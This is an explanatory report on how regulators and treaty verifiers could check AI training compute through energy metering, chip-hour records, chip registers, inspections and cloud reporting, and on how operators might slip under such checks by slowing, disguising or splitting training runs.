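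Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token the model produces, inference accounts for 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, of the operations. If the developer uses only a quarter of the tokens, inference accounts for 57%. Inference takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory when they produce text. If chips performed operations a quarter as fast during inference as during training, inference would take up 57% of chip time in the first case and 84% in the second. These figures are illustrative, and the real shares depend on the developer's methods.

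None of the four studies includes a reinforcement learning workload. The nearest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who disguised ordinary training by mixing it with inference. A classifier fitted without any examples of disguised training detected 52–60% of these runs. After they refitted it with examples of other disguises, it detected 87–100%.

If one group of chips produces the answers and another adjusts the model, the adjusting group's power draw should still rise and fall with each iteration. This pattern would be harder to detect at a site meter, which also records the other group's irregular load, and that load may be several times as large. Sensors on individual chips could identify the adjusting group, but the chips producing answers would look like ordinary servers. Kimpson's comparison with declared work might not flag them either, because the operator could truthfully have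 declared that they generate text.

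## What total energy reveals about total computation

Slowing a training run lowers its power draw, but the run still needs about the same total energy. Slowing it therefore doesn't help the operator avoid detection if the verifier meters the site continuously and the site does no other work.

Most large sites do other work, though, so the verifier has to judge whether the site's total energy fits the work the operator has declared. Energy gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations.

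### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on what it is calculating. For *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of one size on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much.

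Number format affected energy per operation the most. With the data and memory use unchanged, the format that used the most energy, 32-bit, used 13.5 times as much per operation as the one that used the least, 8-bit. The verifier may be able to check the format, but the other causes of variation are harder to observe.

Changing only the data made a 1.88-fold difference, because circuits use energy when they switch between 0 and 1, and some data makes them switch more often. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) also found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when they changed the values in a matrix multiplication but not its size.

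Memory use changed the energy by only 4% in large matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch. The effect could be much larger in other computations, since fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from the small memory beside the circuits. Differences in voltage might change the energy by another factor of about 1.5. Idle power draw also varies, and a meter can't separate it from the power used for computation.

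Chips often perform more operations than training strictly needs, because developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. A verifier who didn't know about this recomputation could mistake the extra energy for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, an increase of a third. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that recomputing every block of a model reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth.

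### An upper limit on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work could take place without the site's energy use looking suspicious. They express this amount as a fraction, β, of the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could perform in the same period at the published peak speed for the declared number format. If a machine's capacity is 10^26 operations in a month and β is 0.1, the verifier can't rule out 10^25 undeclared operations in that month.

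The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption. If an operator declares work that never ran, the energy set aside for it can be used for something else.

Undeclared work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the total is higher than the declared work could explain. But the declared work has a range of plausible energy costs. If its real cost is near the bottom of that range, other work can use the difference without causing an alarm. The range of possible idle draw leaves room for more. Dividing the available energy by the lowest possible cost of an undeclared operation gives the energy limit:

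Energy limit = (declared share × range of energy per declared operation + range of idle power / peak speed) / lowest energy per undeclared operation

The declared share is the declared work as a fraction of capacity.

Undeclared work also needs chip time that the declared work leaves free, which gives the capacity limit:

Capacity limit = (1 − declared share) × speed ratio

The speed ratio is the chip's peak speed in the undeclared work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. On an A100, the ratio is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the undeclared work uses 8-bit numbers.

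β is the smaller of the two limits. Declaring more work raises the energy limit, because there is more uncertainty about how much energy that work needed, but it lowers the capacity limit. A fully occupied chip has no time for anything else, and on a nearly idle chip any extra work soon stands out. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to plan for the declared share at which β is largest.

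### Measurements on the A100

For declared work in 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Their range for idle power was 41.2 W wide after they allowed for a 5% error in the meter. The cheapest undeclared operation added 0.51 picojoules. With the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the two limits are:

Energy limit = (1.09 × declared share + 0.13) / 0.51

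Capacity limit = 2 × (1 − declared share)

They are equal when the declared share is 42%, and β is then 1.16. So a verifier who has a power meter and has confirmed the number format can't rule out that the chip did more undeclared work than it could have done by running 16-bit operations for the whole period. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster than 16-bit ones.

At that point, uncertainty about the declared work is equivalent to 143 W and uncertainty about idle draw to 41 W. Together they equal about half of the 370 W that a fully loaded A100 draws.

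The bound of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the least favourable value of each quantity, which a real chip may not be able to reach all at once. It also uses published peak speeds, and it falls to 0.91 with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues achieved. The undeclared operations that used the least energy in their measurements multiplied zeros, so they produced nothing useful.

To find out how much of this was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of jobs with the same declared work and nearly the same energy use, where one job in each pair also did undeclared work. The energy test missed undeclared work equal to 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity. In the last case the declared work used 0.216 of capacity, so the chip did almost twice as much undeclared work. The calculated bound for that declared share is 0.72. The true worst case for a verifier with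 only a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

### How further checks reduce the bound

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| Added check or assumption | Largest β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a trusted meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
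| The verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed and memory use of the original | 0.34 |
| Each undeclared operation costs at least as much as in two tests with part of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chips stay in use throughout, so their idle draw is never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The verifier can repeat the declared work with the same data to find how much energy it should have used. The β of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. The measurements on three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. β rises to about 0.54 if the difference is 0.2 picojoules per operation, the value Kimpson and colleagues use for chips from different makers.

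The verifier also needs to know the clock speed, because it determines the voltage and so the energy per operation. Without that information, repeating the work reduces β only to about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a way the operator can't falsify, the site could lock its clocks, or an antenna might pick up the frequency from outside. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready, so a verifier could not yet rely on the 0.34 figure or on the lower figures that build on it.

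The reduction to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in two configurations. The one that used less energy added at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times as much as multiplying zeros. They do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy. Assuming instead that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, as most training does, reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has also repeated the declared work.

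The last step narrows the range of idle power to 31 W, which lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059. Idle power accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. If the verifier had a trusted measurement of it, β would fall to 0.030.

Even 0.059 is less precise than it may sound, since it corresponds to about 46 W per card, an eighth of an A100's full power. The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the supply cable would include power conversion and cooling, which would add uncertainty.

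### Estimating the size of an honest run

β describes the worst case, with an operator who exploits every uncertainty. If the verifier knows roughly what kind of training is taking place, energy gives a much better estimate.

*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a first test, which a summer fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory ran on a small single-board computer. The estimates for 21 simulated training runs had an average error of 4.5%. But in 59% of the 200 ways of dividing the runs between calibration and testing, at least one estimate was wrong by more than 10%.

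In a follow-up posted on an online forum in 2026, the same researcher used two linked Nvidia V100s, chips from the generation before the A100. The estimator took readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, and applied this formula:

Estimated FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for traffic between chips − overhead power × time) / energy per FLOP

The researcher fitted the constants on two-thirds of 88 training configurations and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. Software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. The median error was 15.1% with all three kinds of reading and 12.9% with power alone, so the extra readings made the estimates slightly worse. A small neural network that used all three reduced the error to 10.4%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a 10.4% error is about 10^25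 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

The researcher then tried five types of disguise. The most effective raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be at California's threshold of 10^26. When a run was interrupted, the monitoring program recorded it as four separate jobs, which would matter for any rule that applies to each run separately. Limiting the chips' power did not noticeably affect the estimates, as one would expect from a method that adds up energy. This is some evidence that running chips more slowly would not by itself hide computation from an energy meter.

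These results are much better than a β of 1.16 partly because the problem was easier. All the runs on the V100s used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the calibration runs used the same two chips as the test runs. The chips' own sensors and software supplied the readings, so the verifier would have to protect the readings from tampering. The same person designed the estimator and the disguises, and did not test whether the disguised runs would still produce a useful model. The V100 was already an old chip, and two of them are very different from a cluster of thousands.

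### How the uncertainty adds up at a large site

A small percentage of a large site's energy is enough for a large training run. At a site that averages 100 MW, a 5% uncertainty is 5 MW, or 44 GWh over a year. In the H100 example, that is enough for about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.5 times the EU's threshold. B200s could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP with the same energy.

| Average site power | 5% of site power | Energy in a year | Training compute in a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
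|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.5 MW | 4.4 GWh | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 years |
| 100 MW | 5 MW | 44 GWh | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 1 GW | 50 MW | 438 GWh | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 81 days |

An operator can therefore evade an energy check with a fixed percentage error in the same way as a power threshold, by training more slowly. At a 100 MW site, a 5% error is enough to hide any run slowed until it draws less than 5 MW. This effective threshold rises with the size of the site. With the same 5% error, at sites above 200 MW it exceeds the 10 MW at which satellites reliably find a separate site. For the largest sites, hiding a run among declared work could therefore be easier than building a separate site for it.

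To limit the uncertainty to 10^25 FLOP a year, the verifier would have to know the energy needed for the declared work to within about 1.1% at a 100 MW site and 0.11% at a 1 GW site. An electricity meter may be accurate enough for the 100 MW site, but the verifier also needs to know the energy per operation. The differences of 2–3% between A100s of the same model already exceed both margins.

β gives higher totals. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 operations in a year at its published 16-bit peak. With a β of 0.059, up to 1.8 × 10^26 of them could be undeclared. With a β of 0.34, the figure is about 1.1 × 10^27. These numbers are only illustrations, because Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s one at a time and give no bound for many chips together. Each chip has its own spare capacity, and the operator can choose how to spread the declared work among them, so the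 true bound for a cluster may not be the single-chip figure multiplied by the number of chips.

The total of 1.8 × 10^26 is four times the figure for the 100 MW site because the cluster is larger, drawing about 140 MW, and because a β of 0.059 represents about an eighth of a chip's power rather than 5%.

Whether this much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a fixed total. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An uncertainty of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year at one site is 180 times the lowest limit but less than a fifth of the highest. Under the highest limit, energy accounting could be useful at a single cluster of this size, but the combined uncertainty at six such clusters would exceed the limit. Two of the proposals also require licensing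 or monitoring above 10^25 FLOP, and energy readings alone would not be enough to enforce that at a site this large.

### Does watching for longer help?

Longer observation reduces the random error in a measurement of average power. If the errors in the readings are independent, this error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the observation time. An undeclared job that adds a constant amount of power therefore becomes easier to detect the longer the observation lasts.

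A stretched run is different because its total energy is fixed. If it uses an extra energy E and lasts for the whole observation, it adds E/T to the average power. The strength of the signal compared with the random error is

Signal / error ∝ (E / T) / (1 / √T) = E / √T

If a run uses the same total energy but lasts four times as long, the added power falls to a quarter while the random error falls only to a half. The ratio of added power to random error therefore halves, which makes the run harder to detect.

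Random error is unlikely to be the main difficulty, however. Suppose a verifier reads a 100 MW site's power once an hour, and each reading has an independent random error of 1 MW. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP adds 4.5 MW if it lasts 90 days and 0.55 MW if it lasts two years. The random error in the average is about 0.02 MW over 90 days and 0.008 MW over two years, so the added power is about 210 times the error for the shorter run and 73 times for the longer one. Both runs would be obvious if the verifier knew exactly how much power the declared work should need.

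The verifier doesn't know exactly how much power the declared work should use, and an error in that estimate doesn't average out over time. If the estimate is 1% too high throughout, the verifier expects an extra 1 MW. The 90-day hidden run draws more than that, but the two-year run draws less. A 5% error is larger than both. The hidden run uses 9.7 GWh however long it lasts, while a 1% error adds up to 2.2 GWh over 90 days and 17.5 GWh over two years.

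Using more meters has a similar limit. If 60 switchboards carry similar loads and each has a meter with an independent calibration error of about 1%, the error in their total is only about 0.13%. But an operator who can change the energy per operation can change it in the same direction on every chip, and averaging over meters doesn't remove the resulting error in estimated computation.

For these reasons, longer observation helps detect the iteration rhythm but does not similarly help a check based on total energy. In the day-long simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the run's share of the site's load stayed constant, but a stretched run's share shrinks as the run gets longer.

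Baker and colleagues suggest that when a finding is ambiguous, the verifier ask for clarification and then, if necessary, begin a focused investigation with more frequent checks. That would help if a site used an unusually large amount of energy for its declared work. But if a hidden run's energy use falls within the normal range of uncertainty, the verifier has no reason to investigate that site over any other.

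## Rules that count computation over time

A power threshold can support a limit on total computation if it is so low that a site just below the threshold would take too long to exceed the limit. For the strictest proposed limit, that means monitoring clusters of a few dozen chips. The verifier can instead keep a running count of the computation that each site, chip or customer has done. This requires more access than a single power reading, but slowing a training run does not lower the count.

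### How low a power threshold must be

A power threshold is consistent with a compute threshold if a site just below the power threshold cannot reach the compute threshold within the longest plausible run:

Power threshold × longest plausible run × useful FLOP per joule < compute threshold

The verifier should assume the operator has the most efficient chips it could have, since the verifier may not know which ones are really there. In the worked example, H100s deliver about 2.9 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. A 500 kW site has about 360 of them and performs 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. A two-year run, the longest that seems plausible for most purposes, reaches 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A power threshold of 500 kW is therefore consistent with the EU's rule, but only if the site has H100s. With B200s, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 17 months.

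The table gives the highest power threshold that satisfies the condition for a two-year run. A three-year run would lower each figure by a third.

| Compute threshold | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit with the full theoretical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 55 kW | 35 kW | 17 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 550 kW | 350 kW | 170 kW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 MW | 3.5 MW | 1.7 MW |

All these figures are below 10 MW, the level at which satellites reliably find a site, so a satellite search alone is not enough to enforce any of the three compute thresholds.

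A fixed power threshold also becomes looser as chips improve. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, as EPRI estimates, the amount of computing a 500 kW site can do doubles about every two years. After five years, the site could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, compared with 4.5 × 10^24 on H100s. Legislators would have to halve the power threshold every two years to match a fixed compute threshold. If they also cut the compute threshold to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the power threshold would have to fall to about a quarter each year.

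A threshold based on computing capacity does not loosen as chips become more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a threshold in a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in declared facilities, where inspectors can check how the operator uses them. The draft also bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

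In the worked example, 16 H100s perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate 731 days because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Rahman estimates that the longest plausible run under the agreement is 740 days, so the 16-chip limit has no safety margin on those assumptions. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, which would double the time needed.

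The draft's timetable for registering existing clusters follows similar reasoning. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so the authorities would aim to register it by day 10. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days, so they would aim to register it by day 100. They couldn't register the largest clusters in time, since 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in about three hours.

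### Energy reports that governments already collect

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database by 15 May each year. The purpose is to track their energy efficiency. They report their energy use for the previous calendar year, along with figures such as water use and waste heat, but do not have to say how many AI chips they have or what the chips computed.

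The reports give energy use for the whole year, so stretching out a run does not hide it. But a 90-day run that starts in January does not appear in a report until more than a year after it ends. Operators supply the figures themselves, and sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Authorities must also keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

The database could still give an EU verifier a useful list of sites to examine. Its 500 kW threshold happens to nearly match the EU's compute threshold for a two-year training run. At 1,275 W per chip, 500 kW of IT power runs about 390 H100s, which would perform 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

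The AI Act's own energy requirement applies to models rather than sites. Under Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the computation and time used in training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so there is no regular reporting date. Some open-source models are exempt.

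The AI Office could use these figures to look for inconsistencies. For example, if a provider declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 20 GWh on H100s, it would have used more than twice the energy in the worked example, and the Office could ask it to explain. But a provider that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources, in which case the energy figure provides no independent evidence about the computation. The comparison also wouldn't help find a hidden model, because the provider would presumably file nothing.

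In the United States, the long-running federal surveys do not track individual data centres. Utilities tell the Energy Information Administration (EIA) how much electricity they sell each year to broad classes of customer, so a data centre's use is usually part of the commercial total. The EIA also surveys a sample of commercial buildings once every several years. Neither survey could show that a particular site had passed a threshold.

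The EIA tried a more direct approach in early 2024, when it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use monthly. An industry group and a mining company sued. Within weeks, the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check those reports.

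### Running totals of energy and chip-hours

A running total works only if the records go back far enough. Suppose the verifier adds up computation in separate periods of length W, and the longest plausible run lasts T. An operator who spreads a run of C FLOP evenly over T uses only C × W / T in each period. To catch a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP from yearly totals, the verifier would have to investigate any site that performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. With 90-day totals, the threshold falls to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which 4,000 H100s reach in normal operation.

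A computation total over a short period is therefore little better than a power reading. The verifier should keep the records and add them up over a period at least as long as the longest plausible training run.

Energy is the easiest quantity to add up, but it gives only a loose estimate of computation. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power draw constrains hidden computation "only weakly on its own" and recommend combining it with other measurements. Chip-hours give a firmer upper limit on computation. An H100 can't perform more than 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever data it processes. The worked example assumes 40% of that maximum.

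Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and Ansari considers this the most readily available form of monitoring. Under one proposal, each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. The company would not need to see the customer's code or data, but its records do not include chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

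Permitted work also uses chip-hours, and a large site soon uses more in total than a prohibited run would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that operators keep a register of what their chips do, so that the verifier can check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

In the H100 example, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. The next table shows how much of a site's chip time the verifier would have to account for over two years to rule out an undeclared run of a given size.

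| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in two years | To rule out 10^26 FLOP | To rule out 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 175 million | 60% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 1.75 billion | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 17.5 billion | 99.6% | 99.96% |

If the hidden run used 8-bit numbers, it could need half as many chip-hours, so the verifier would have to account for even more of the site's chip-hours to rule it out. At the largest sites, even a thorough check of the register could miss enough chip-hours for a training run at the EU's threshold.

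### Registering chips

A register of chips shows where computing capacity is, but not how the owner uses it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would submit a list of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The list would give the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Countries would announce transfers 14 days in advance, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

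Unregistered chips are a larger problem for a chip register than slow runs, because slowing a run doesn't remove its chips from the register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. They point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a register that covers 99% of the world's supply could still leave out enough for a large run.

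Inspectors can confirm where chips are by visiting sites and counting them. In the future, inspectors might do this remotely by having chips answer signals from servers at known places. Since a signal can't travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. However, this method needs secure firmware, and someone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Rahman notes that it would be a warning sign if many chips stopped reporting their location at once.

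### Checking what the chips did

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check how operators use registered chips. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer keeps records of each training run. An inspector later retrieves snapshots from some of the chips and asks the developer to prove which run produced them. A snapshot that matches no permitted run is evidence of a violation.

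Stretching the run hardly affects this method, and a simple model shows how many chips the inspectors would have to check. Suppose that n of N registered chips work on a hidden run for m months, and inspectors check s random chips each month for signs of what they did in that month. The chance that the inspectors miss the run is

(1 − n / N)^(s × m) ≈ e^(−s × n × m / N)

Using fewer chips for proportionally longer doesn't change a training run's total chip-months, so inspectors are just as likely to catch it. With 20 million chips on the register, checking about 620 a month gives a 95% chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run, whether it uses 32,000 H100s for three months or 4,000 for two years. On average, the inspectors would find the shorter run after about a month and the longer one after about eight.

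For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to check about 62,000 chips a month for the same chance of detection. Real inspections would need larger samples if some snapshots were missing or hard to interpret.

The verifier can also re-run parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. This helps show whether the declared work took place, which energy accounting can't do. If the verifier picks the parts at random, a longer run gives it more chances to find a false declaration, much as with sampling chips. But the operator has to provide code, data and saved models. A matching result also isn't conclusive, because the operator might have designed the code or data to deceive the check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deception among the unsolved technical problems.

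A meter inside each chip would come closest to what a compute threshold requires, because it would count the operations themselves. In one design that Ansari describes, small circuits deduct each authorised computation from an allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. H100s already have operation counters, but these were designed for finding faults, and an operator could interfere with them through the firmware. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so it is unlikely to help before the early 2030s.

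The table compares these methods with financial records and whistleblowers. The entries for burden and confidentiality are approximate judgements.

| Method | Does stretching defeat it? | Access needed | Burden on small sites | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy totals | Not directly, but a run can stay within the uncertainty about other work | A trusted meter | Low | Low; shows how busy a site is |
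| Chip-hour totals | No, if the records cover the whole run | Billing records or job logs | Low for cloud customers, higher for owners | Moderate; shows who uses how much |
| Chip register and location | No, but it does not show use | Sales records, inspections or secure firmware | Rises as the size limit falls | Moderate; reveals sites and capacity |
| Inspected chip logs | Hardly | New firmware, chip samples and training records | Moderate | High unless the snapshots are protected |
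| Re-running declared work | No | Code, data, saved models and trusted computers | High | High |
| Meters inside chips | No | New chips | Low once installed | Low if they report only a count |
| Financial records | Partly, because purchases are smaller | Company accounts and sales records | Low | Moderate |
| Whistleblowers | Partly; fewer people know, but for longer | Legal protection and a safe way to report | Very low | Depends on what staff may disclose |

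### Runs divided among sites

The consistency condition applies to one site at a time. Rahman finds that an operator willing to pay more could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold by dividing a run among sites too small to register.

Rahman's main countermeasure is to track chips, because a divided run is less efficient and needs more of them. Limits on unregistered sites should cover both memory and speed. Otherwise, an operator can fit larger models at each site by choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Rahman recommends a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that it would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues now includes this limit.

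More sites also need more people to install and maintain them, and any of those people could report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, but it does not cover training runs. Such programmes are much less effective against a foreign government, whose employees may be unable to report safely.

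Financial investigators can look for large purchases of chips that don't match a company's declared business. Stretching a training run over more time makes this harder because the run then needs less hardware. The hardware for a two-year run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2 million, which would be easy to overlook in a large company's accounts.

Short-notice inspections can follow up on any of these leads. Between 2011 and 2022, the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, visiting each of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW once would take nearly 28 years, so inspectors would need other evidence to decide where to go. Rahman recommends coordinating visits to all the suspected sites, because some newer training methods let a run continue after losing a few sites.

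Two other measures look less promising. Capping internet speeds would hinder divided runs but impose an extreme burden on everyone else, and Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective. None of the recommended measures rates higher than "medium" against a state.

### Runs divided among cloud companies

An operator can also divide a run among several cloud accounts or companies, so that each one sees a job below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add these jobs together:

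1. Each cloud company verifies its customers' identities and records the total operations, speed and network bandwidth of each job.
2. It marks a job as possible training if any of these figures is high enough.
3. A central body adds up each customer's possible training jobs across companies. It includes jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data.
4. If the combined total or the combined speed passes a threshold, inspectors look more closely.

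Counting total computation catches a run stretched over a long time, as long as the central body keeps its records. Following the consistency condition, Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that a run below it would take at least three to four years, by which time they expect the model to be out of date. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the useful speed of 2,600 H100s in the worked example. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about 38 times the peak speed of those chips.

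Many customers who only serve models to users would also exceed a threshold this low. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to miss fewer runs, and they assume there will be few customers to inspect. That may no longer be realistic, since the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are enough for several thousand jobs of this size.

They argue that the method would work but do not test it on real cloud records. It depends on companies in rival countries sharing data, and on identity checks that can link accounts belonging to the same operator. It would also miss a training run split into jobs that are each too small to be flagged as possible training.

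### How far should monitoring extend?

The case for monitoring small clusters is strongest if even a modest training run could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues fear that more advanced AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can reliably predict how much computation a dangerous model would need. They therefore set the limit below the training compute of some existing models.

Such a low limit makes power monitoring much less useful. They judge that it helps find clusters of 10,000 H100s or more but not clusters of 1,000 or fewer. For smaller clusters, they rely more on mandatory reports, sales records and whistleblowers. They still expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, but the agreement covers clusters as small as 17 chips.

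The plan would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but it could affect universities and small companies. Many of these would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips and to review the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. They acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information, impose costs on industry and give governments powers they might abuse. They think these risks are smaller than those of continuing to develop AI as companies do now.

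Baker and colleagues prefer a narrower scope, partly to limit intrusion. They would monitor only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, protect confidential data by technical means and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. But the consistency condition limits the rules this scope can support. In the worked example, 2,000 H100s perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. Monitoring at that scale could support a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but in the same time an operator could exceed the EU's threshold with about 400 chips and the draft agreement's limit with about 40.

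Better technology could make wide monitoring less intrusive, but most of it is not ready. Ansari finds that the methods an international treaty would need most, such as secure meters inside chips, are also the least developed. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical inspections could often replace them. The draft agreement goes further and requires the operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't establish that it is free of prohibited training, even if all the chips' work was permitted.
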